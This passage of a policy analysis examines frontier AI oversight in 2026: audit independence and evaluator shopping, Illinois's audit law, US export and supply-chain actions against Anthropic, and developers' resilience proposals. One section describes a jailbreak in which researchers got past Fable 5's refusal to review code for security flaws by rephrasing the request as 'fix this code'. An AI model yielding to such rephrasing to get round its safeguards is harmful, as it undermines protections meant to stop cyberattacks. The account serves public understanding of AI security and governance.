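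Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. American banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees, so being paid by the company does not rule out independence. The important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

That choice allows evaluator shopping, in which a company looks for the evaluator likely to give the most favourable answer. Suppose a company's monitoring has a serious flaw, and even an honest evaluator has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company hires one at random, it has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can privately ask three for a preliminary opinion and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

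A company could make this harder by disclosing every evaluator it had approached and why any of them left. A stronger remedy is to have someone else assign the auditor. Esther Duflo and other economists tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking an opinion about misalignment would be much harder than rechecking a pollution reading, but AI audits could use random assignment and a central fund once there were enough qualified auditors.

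### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois will be the first state to require an outside audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Every year, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law and assess the internal controls it uses to comply. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

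The developer must give the auditor its unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. This presumably bars the auditor from owning shares in the developer but still lets it charge for the audit, since the developer hires the auditor.

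| | The Accord | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Risks, incidents and company practices | Compliance with the law, and internal controls for compliance |
| Who chooses the outsider | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays | Not specified | METR's donors; companies provide access and tokens | The company |
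| Access | Not specified | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | All reasonably necessary materials, unredacted |
| Publication | Not specified | No veto on findings about risk; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

State officials receive the redacted report too. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles them to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Officials who doubted a redaction might therefore have to open an investigation to see the redacted text.

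A larger weakness is that the law lets developers write their own safety frameworks. If a framework promises one round of biological tests a year, a developer could pass that part of the audit by running one round, even if it released six models. The audit would still help catch failures to follow the framework, which a company may not have noticed.

Accountants have spent generations settling what a proper audit includes, but frontier AI has no comparable standards. An Illinois auditor looking for best practices in 2028 may well turn to the standards that the Accord's signers are now writing for themselves. If nobody else contributes to them, the companies will be audited against standards they helped write.

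## Government orders to one company and when it may refuse

The signers of the Accord decide what to promise and whom to hire. A government can also act against a single developer without its consent or any general law on AI. American officials did this to Anthropic twice in 2026, first over how the military could use its models and then over who could use them. They also asked developers for things that no known law required.

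### Four powers over a single developer

The Commerce Department decides which American technologies need a licence to go abroad. It usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, a confidential written notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Officials have used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received one in 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2026).

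A supply-chain-risk designation is a procurement power that lets the Pentagon remove a supplier's products from its own systems and bar contractors from using them in their work for the department. Officials had traditionally associated this power with hostile or compromised suppliers.

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand safety test results, also lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but chose a designation instead. A company may generally reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, so a developer could argue that its limits on use are among those terms. Nobody has tested whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model without its restrictions. That looks more like ordering a new product than getting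 priority for an existing one.

The mildest power is the freedom of any large buyer to set its terms and go elsewhere if a supplier refuses them.

| Power | What officials must show | Notice | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A ground in the export rules, such as an unacceptable risk of diversion to a foreign military-intelligence user | None in advance | Appeal inside the Commerce Department; in court, mainly a claim that officials exceeded their powers or broke the constitution |
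| Supply-chain designation under the 2018 act | A significant risk, a national security need, and no less intrusive measure reasonably available | Normally a chance to respond first; afterwards if the need is urgent | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
| Defense Production Act order | That the order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | The order itself | Reject it on a listed ground, ask for an exception, or go to court; wilful disobedience is a crime |
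| Procurement terms | Little beyond ordinary contracting law | The proposed contract or amendment | Decline the terms; claim money owed if the government ends the contract |

An is-informed letter gives a company the least protection of the four. It takes effect immediately, can stay secret, and is issued under a statute that exempts export decisions from most ordinary court review.

### The export order of June 2026

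Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. According to the think tank CEPA, when Fable refused to review some code for security flaws, the researchers simply asked it to "fix this code".

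Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the licence requirement covered foreign users everywhere and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

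In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the directive but disagreed with it. The company argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

A second letter on June 26 let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It did not cover Fable, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable became available again the next day.

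Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company changed and promised. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them
- to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the safeguards it builds in response
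- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It is unclear how much these promises influenced the withdrawal. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick referring to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, but gives no explanation of which changes satisfied officials.

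### Two accounts of the same day

The two sides disagree about most of what happened before the letter. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP. But in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

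Anthropic and government officials also disagree about the release itself. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved it, while officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the June 2 order, which set up a voluntary process. Relations were already poor because officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over access to Mythos by a foreign telecoms company that they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the company without needing a threat.

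The main dispute is over how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. This is fairly good evidence that the Amazon technique added little, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and a more serious jailbreak could still have existed. The government has published no technical evidence in reply. It may have had good secret evidence, but its letter gave no reasons, so neither Anthropic nor the public could judge.

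### Whether the order was lawful

The letter raises two main legal doubts. First, it relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet it covered every foreign national. Second, it treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the opposite view of remote access to software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many members thought it lacked that power.

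The government could argue that access to a model may leak some of the technology, because a foreign rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the replies. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing, since the export rules already exclude finished software from the rule on foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as controlled information if they help someone attack computers. However, he criticizes the letter for applying no standard.

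A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before any court had settled the matter. The withdrawal left little for a judge to reverse.

Equal treatment is another weak point. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the government had tested all models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted. A company that receives such an order should ask for the same information in writing.

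### The dispute over military use

By June, Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It would not let the military use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a new contract allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

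On February 27, 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3, and the Pentagon notified the company the next day. He used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, both on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and set aside one designation in August. The statute behind that designation covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin found that openly enforcing limits in a contract was neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking out. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that they wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic".

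In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war. On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

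That case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into a model as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it, because otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced terms officials disliked.

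Henderson seems to have the better argument about the ruling's reach. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, and most software companies can change their products through updates. On the majority's reading, many of these companies are potential supply-chain risks, and only the official's judgement determines which ones the government excludes.

The two courts also disagree about retaliation. The Washington majority found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had kept buying from the company through years of such statements and acted only when negotiations failed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls this inconsistent with Lin's findings. The firm also thinks Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court, filed on October 13, has a better chance than most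 such requests.

That request was still pending in mid-November. Lin's injunction stands, but the designation upheld in Washington is also in force, so contractors may not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a covered Pentagon contract. It remains unclear whether this ban applies to an accounting program that includes Claude. The Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

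### What other developers agreed with the Pentagon

xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the collapse. According to the extracts it published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but may not have them independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud and keeps control of its own safety software. After criticism, it added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

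OpenAI's limits covered much the same subjects as Anthropic's but came from a different source. OpenAI mostly wrote the government's existing rules into its contract and said that those versions would still apply if officials later relaxed the rules. Anthropic wanted its own exclusions, which would hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI got its contract, but its limits depend more heavily on the government's rules being good.

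### Who should decide on military uses

Voters can remove a president and members of Congress who make bad decisions about war, but not the chief executive of an AI company. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a kind of veto over national defence. The Pentagon cannot easily inspect a model to find out what it will refuse, so a commander may discover a restriction only when the model refuses a task in the middle of a mission. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, the armed forces would have to follow five sets of rules that nobody had voted for. On this view, a company with moral objections should put them to Congress like anyone else and then supply what the law allows.

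The case for the supplier starts with the fact that Congress has passed no law requiring AI companies to sell to the military. People in a free society may ordinarily decline work they think is wrong, and a company's staff and owners keep that freedom when the customer is a government. The developer may also know that its model is too unreliable to choose targets. And "lawful" can be a low standard. American agencies can legally buy a good deal of personal data about citizens, and AI makes it much cheaper to assemble that data into a record of someone's life, which was not practical when Congress wrote the surveillance laws.

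Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to. Elected officials should decide what the armed forces do, but that doesn't oblige a particular company to help. The Pentagon was entitled to insist on its terms and buy elsewhere, as it did, and Anthropic could rightly refuse those terms if it stated its limits openly and didn't cut off soldiers who were relying on the model.

The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use. That is reasonable where Claude would do part of a military job, because Claude's restrictions would then apply to that work. It is much harder to justify where a contractor's accounts department uses Claude. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, which fits badly with a claim of urgent danger.

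A supplier has a weaker case for refusing if the military has no alternative. If only one developer had a model that could stop a serious attack, many people could die if it refused. Congress could then require the company to sell, with a hearing and compensation, and the company would need a much stronger reason to refuse than a general dislike of military work.

### Requests without an order

OpenAI has confirmed the request to limit GPT-5.6. Its June 26 announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, described the first customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and the arrangement as a short-term step. That does not show that officials approved each customer, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls the partners "government-approved". The difference between telling the government about customers and getting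 its approval may be small if a company submits a list and waits for an answer, particularly two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's product.

There is less evidence for the second request. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to confine later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The report relied on people familiar with the matter. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) found no public confirmation or denial from the agency or the companies.

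VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a similar account. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, and that the administration asked the labs to pause. It is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. He also reports that the agency has privately "rejected or pulled back" some models. If so, officials have been operating something close to the compulsory licensing that the June order disclaimed.

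In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the companies had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and were keeping their methods secret. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Given two separate news reports, the request was therefore probably made, but its exact terms are unknown.

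The companies' argument works well against a complete halt but less well against the other reported request, because a small, closely guarded team could keep looking for weaknesses while giving thieves fewer chances. A company should also consider that the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may sometimes want a weakness to stay secret. It is somewhat reassuring that, in this case, the agency publicly urged everyone to move to newer encryption.

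Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that on the same day the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called on the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". So an official can use a vague promise to support a request that the company did not foresee when it signed.

### Choosing a response

A company can comply, comply while contesting the decision, refuse and go to court, or withdraw the product. Five considerations affect the choice, and the four cases differ on nearly all of them.

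| | Legality | Reasons given | Equal treatment | Urgency | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | Doubtful | None in the letter | One company | Disputed | Lifted after 18 days |
| Supply-chain designation | Upheld under one statute, rejected under another | Written findings | One company | Accepted by the appeals court | In force after nine months |
| GPT-5.6 request | No known order | Cyber risk, in general terms | Similar limits on Mythos 5 | Plausible | General release after two weeks |
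| Cryptography request | No known order | Reported, not published | At least two companies | Serious, but over weeks | A pause can end; defenders cannot recover lost time |

**Complying** is usually right when a request is short-term, has a believable safety reason and is easy to reverse. OpenAI's delay fits that description. But an unwritten request leaves the company nothing to appeal against, and such requests can become normal through repetition. OpenAI was sensible to disclose the request and call the arrangement temporary.

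Complying can make sense even when officials are probably wrong. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a reported flaw is harmless, but leaving the model online for two weeks would cause $10 billion of damage if officials are right. The expected damage is 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million. If withdrawing the model costs $20 million a day, two weeks cost $280 million, so the developer should withdraw it. But defenders also use these models to find flaws. If losing the model for two weeks exposed them to another $300 million of damage, withdrawal would cost $580 million, more than the expected damage from leaving the model online.

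**Comply and contest.** A company should obey an official order with a plausible legal basis until a court suspends it, even if the company reaches a different conclusion about the order's merits. Otherwise, companies would obey only the orders they agreed with. Anthropic did roughly this in June, when it shut down the models, published its objections and negotiated. The weakness of this approach is that courts are slow. Anthropic's supply-chain case took 200 days from petition to judgment, longer than the five months between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.2. A developer can win in court after the product has lost most of its value, so it has a strong incentive to settle on whatever terms officials offer.

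A company can refuse a government's demand and litigate, but declining a contract is different from defying a binding order. Declining a contract breaks no law, and Anthropic was free to do that and then challenge the consequences in court. Defying the export letter would have been far more serious, because Anthropic risked criminal penalties and, if the officials had been right about the danger, nobody could have undone an attack made in the meantime. A company should openly defy an order only if it is clearly unlawful, or if it requires the company to take part in a grave wrong such as killing civilians, where obeying first and suing later would come too late.

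A company can respond to a government order by withdrawing the product. Anthropic had little choice but to do this in June, since it could not separate foreign users from American ones. A company may also choose to stop selling a product altogether rather than sell it on terms it thinks are wrong. Withdrawal is less useful against the Defense Production Act, which exists to make unwilling suppliers deliver. A developer leaving a military contract should also give the customer time to replace the model, because the people who depend on it did not set the contract's terms.

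## Developers' requests that society prepare for AI risks

A developer that withdraws a dangerous model protects people only from that model, because an attacker can switch to a competitor's model or download an open-weight one. In its April 2026 plan for cyber defence, OpenAI considered it unlikely that frontier hacking ability would stay concentrated. Developers therefore want governments to invest in societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harms such as AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks.

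Companies also have too little reason to pay for defences that protect everyone. Suppose a warning system for epidemics costs $1 billion a year and prevents $5 billion in expected losses. The country should buy it, but a company that would bear 2% of those losses saves only $100 million. It cannot charge others for the protection, because they get it whether or not they pay. Cyber defence is partly different because many large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems, as OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* points out, but a small water utility often cannot.

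These are good arguments for government action, but they don't settle who should pay. A government can build the warning system and charge part of the cost to companies whose products increase the danger.

### What developers want governments to build

The second part of Anthropic's June framework is about resilience. The company wants work to start now, because stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build and nobody can create them during a crisis.

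Anthropic wants governments to require gene-synthesis screening. Laboratories can order custom DNA from a supplier or make it on a benchtop machine, so suppliers and machine makers would both have to check orders for known or predicted hazards and verify customers who ask for worrying sequences. Checking only for known threats may miss a sequence designed with AI. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, listed among the first users in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, is working on screening sequences by what they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly called for DNA screening in June, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Giants Unite on Biosecurity*.

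Since screening can fail, Anthropic also wants disease surveillance that can detect an unfamiliar germ. If an outbreak started, essential workers would have respirators from a stockpile, hospitals and schools would have cleaner air, and factories could quickly switch to making a new vaccine.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic wants public money to pay for maintaining the open-source software on which much of the internet depends, and for engineers to help water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives, school districts and regional hospitals. Under its proposals, operators of critical infrastructure would have to install security updates at a set frequency. The government would keep spare control equipment for electricity and water systems in case an attack destroyed the equipment in use.

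OpenAI is less specific in its June blueprint. It wants investment in biodefence, cybersecurity and rapid response, so that defensive abilities grow faster than offensive ones. Khan objects that nobody can manage or verify that goal without a way to measure it, and that attackers may progress faster than defenders in parts of biology.

OpenAI's resilience plan also includes stronger export controls, more computing power and energy, and a ban on federal use of frontier models that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. These may be good policies, but they would also help OpenAI's business. Khan warns that the ban could leave the government with only a few established companies to buy from.

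Both developers want legal protection for sharing safety information with competitors. Cybersecurity law offers a precedent for sharing narrow facts, such as the signs of a particular attack. Khan thinks it offers much less support for sharing best practices or lessons about releases, because competitors could use the same channel to coordinate when they launch products.

Anthropic admits that plans for making society resilient to loss of control over AI are less developed. It suggests developing ways to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control and to contain them or shut them down. For now, the public has few defences against this risk, so the company's own precautions matter even more.

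### From a warning to a response

Much of the work of preparing for AI risks falls to governments, as with disease surveillance. One method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, without looking for one particular germ. Staff collect samples, a laboratory sequences them, and software flags anything unfamiliar or unusually common. Experts then check what was flagged, and health officials decide what to do.

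An early alert is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, an alert that comes 20 days sooner arrives four doublings earlier, when one-sixteenth as many people are infected.

OpenAI would mainly supply software. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), it offers to support tools that spot anomalies and sort suspicious sequences. The Miami Herald reports that OpenAI gives vetted developers and government partners free access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI looks to governments to provide places to test the tools and, more generally, to fund testing and support manufacturing and surge capacity.

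Somebody also has to run the sampling sites and laboratories, because free software is of little use to a health department without a sequencing laboratory. Anthropic wants systems at the local, national and international levels, and taxpayers would presumably pay for most of them. Neither company estimates the cost, and Anthropic gives no timetable more specific than "years".

### From a software flaw to a patch

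Somebody has to find a software flaw, the software's maintainer has to confirm and fix it, and every operator has to install the patch. AI already helps a good deal with finding flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review that used frontier models, including OpenAI's, on 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's cyber response team also used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in router software, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. These results are good evidence that the models find real flaws, but they don't show how many router owners installed the fixes.

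In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidized access to its cyber models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that operators of essential services in the United States get priority. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* describes the commitment as subsidized access over six months.

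The government's share of the work is larger and would take longer. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as it does now, each in less than seven days. Governments would also have to help operators replace equipment that is too old to patch. That could take years, and a six-month subsidy might run out before a small utility had finished listing its machines.

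The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If one engineer could look after 50 of them and cost $200,000 a year, sending engineers to help them all would take 1,000 engineers and cost only $200 million a year, not counting new equipment.

### Work and the gains from AI

Developers make a similar argument about jobs. If one company slows the replacement of workers, its customers can buy from a competitor that does not. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) therefore proposes government measures that depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

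At about 5% unemployment, the government would extend the investment accounts it now seeds for children to all working-age adults, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer tax credits to companies that move workers into new roles, and wage insurance to people who lose their jobs and take lower-paid ones. If the insurance covered half the difference in pay, a bookkeeper who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself by getting people back to work sooner, but notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

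If unemployment reached about 10%, jobless benefits would automatically last longer, and people who had used them up could get monthly payments. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the loss of jobs if they applied to every company. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the government might need a basic income and new taxes, perhaps on AI use. Anthropic names these as candidates but is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them.

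OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April, includes benefits that follow workers from job to job, support that expands automatically when disruption passes a threshold, and a tax system that relies more on capital. The Decoder also mentions trials of a four-day week without a pay cut. In November, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested new forms of profit-sharing, as well as tax incentives for workers who learn AI skills, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*.

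OpenAI's most ambitious idea is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share of the gains from AI. The April summary named no source of funding. In July, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) described a reported offer to donate 1% to 5% of the company. That stake would be worth $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

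A broader version would take 5% stakes in six large companies, together worth about $800 billion. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if prices rose 10% a year. They consider this far too little, since Social Security alone will need another $2.6 trillion by 2032. That comparison is harsh, because nobody expects the fund to pay for the whole government. But divided among 340 million people, the money comes to only about $410 per person per year, which would not replace a lost wage.

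Public ownership would also give the government a reason to regulate lightly. If it held $42.5 billion of OpenAI shares, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the public $4.25 billion. In a later interview, President Trump said only that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

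### Money committed and money proposed

Companies have committed much less than their proposals would cost. Alongside its economic framework, Anthropic pledged $350 million for research and fellowships. Fortune (2026) found "scant details" about the research money at launch. OpenAI's nonprofit arm is committing $1 billion to areas including health, the economic effects of AI and resilience, according to TechRadar's *'AI will also present new threats to society'*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers much smaller grants for work on its policy ideas.

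| Contribution | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research fund | $200 million | Trials and evaluations of economic policies | Committed |
| Anthropic fellowships | $150 million | Early-career people who help communities benefit from AI | Committed |
| OpenAI cyber programme | $1 billion | Subsidized models, training and support | Committed, largely in kind |
| OpenAI's nonprofit arm | $1 billion | Health, economic effects and resilience | Committed across all three areas |
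| OpenAI policy grants | Up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in model credits | Research on its policy ideas | Pilot programme; choosing recipients in June |
| OpenAI shares | 1% to 5% of the company | Public Wealth Fund | Reported proposal |
| Taxes on AI companies | No figure | Income support if job losses are severe | Anthropic is willing to pay a "fair share" |
| Public biological and cyber defences | No total | Measures in both companies' plans | Requested from governments |

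If OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is the normal price of services that cost it $400 million to provide, the company gives up closer to $400 million, and some of the utilities may later become paying customers. Anthropic's $350 million commitment is useful for learning which policies work, but it is tiny compared with the problem. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and $350 million would come to roughly $21 for each of them.

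Anthropic makes a better kind of promise about electricity in its *Policy*, where it commits to covering price increases, transmission lines and substations tied to its own data centres. The promise has no fixed total, but the payment should rise with the costs Anthropic causes. Lost jobs and cyberattacks are much harder to trace to one developer, so a similar arrangement for those harms would probably need a tax on the whole industry.

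### Who carries the burden

Requests like these can improve a national framework by bringing in health departments, cyber agencies and DNA suppliers, which can reduce the harm from an attack even if the attacker used a foreign model. A law that regulates only frontier developers will not supply nurses with respirators or repair a water utility's software.

Developers' requests that society prepare for AI risks can shift costs and blame to the public. Suppose a thief steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital that had not installed a two-month-old patch. The developer could truthfully say that it had asked the government to help hospitals with patching, but that would not excuse its failure to protect the model.

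Khan finds a related problem in OpenAI's definition of safety. It covers cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, job losses and consumer harm. These concerns prompted most AI regulation and create continuing costs for companies that sell products. Khan considers the narrow definition defensible because it covers catastrophic risks, but also convenient because it shifts the burden from developers to government.

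The best reply is that catastrophic risks need a separate law. An agency needs biologists and access to secrets to test whether a model could help make a weapon, but employment lawyers to investigate a biased hiring tool. A power to block models is also harder to abuse if it is limited to a few named dangers, as Anthropic proposes. Khan agrees that a narrow mandate is easier to administer in principle, but there are still no agreed tests for loss of control or automated AI research.

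A focused law is reasonable if other laws still deal with the harms it leaves out. Anthropic would expressly let states regulate child safety and consumer protection. OpenAI would leave youth protection, energy, the environment and AI education to the states, but does not mention privacy, fraud or discrimination. It wants to override only state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", so ordinary fraud laws would probably remain in force. Khan is still right that the blueprint should identify who handles these harms.

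OpenAI does address jobs in its separate economic proposals, but critics doubt its motives. Fortune (2026) reported the charge that the proposals were a cover for "regulatory nihilism", and *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats them as advertising. That description fits a "right to AI", which would promote a product that OpenAI sells, better than it fits higher taxes on capital, which would cost OpenAI's investors money. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Jolyen, thinks Lehane's November agenda promotes the use of AI without doing enough to stop technology companies from keeping most of the gains. Brennan suggests corporate tax reform and incentives to retain human workers.

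### A test for shifted responsibility

To judge such a request, a legislator can ask whether the developer could do the work alone, whether it accepts duties of its own in the meantime, whether it pays a share of the cost, and whether the measure would be worth having even if the developer were wrong about AI.

The table applies them to patching help for small operators, which Anthropic requests and OpenAI already supports, and to Anthropic's proposal for wage insurance.

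| Question | Patching help for small operators | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer do it alone? | Only partly; it can supply models and engineers but cannot make operators install patches | No; it lacks workers' wage records, and other companies' models also replace workers |
| Does it accept duties meanwhile? | Yes; both companies have duties under California law and support compulsory outside testing | Few; Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models and supports compulsory reporting |
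| Does it pay a share? | OpenAI does, largely in kind | Anthropic funds research, but the government would fund the payments |
| Is it worth having anyway? | Yes; criminals exploited unpatched systems long before these models existed | Probably worth a trial; people also lose jobs for other reasons, but the evidence is mixed |

The patching request is a good one, although supporting compulsory testing requires little of a developer until Congress passes a law. OpenAI's contribution would be more useful if it lasted longer and included cash. $1 billion in cash could pay for the 1,000 water-system engineers for five years, at $200 million a year, and the engineers could use whichever company's tools worked best.

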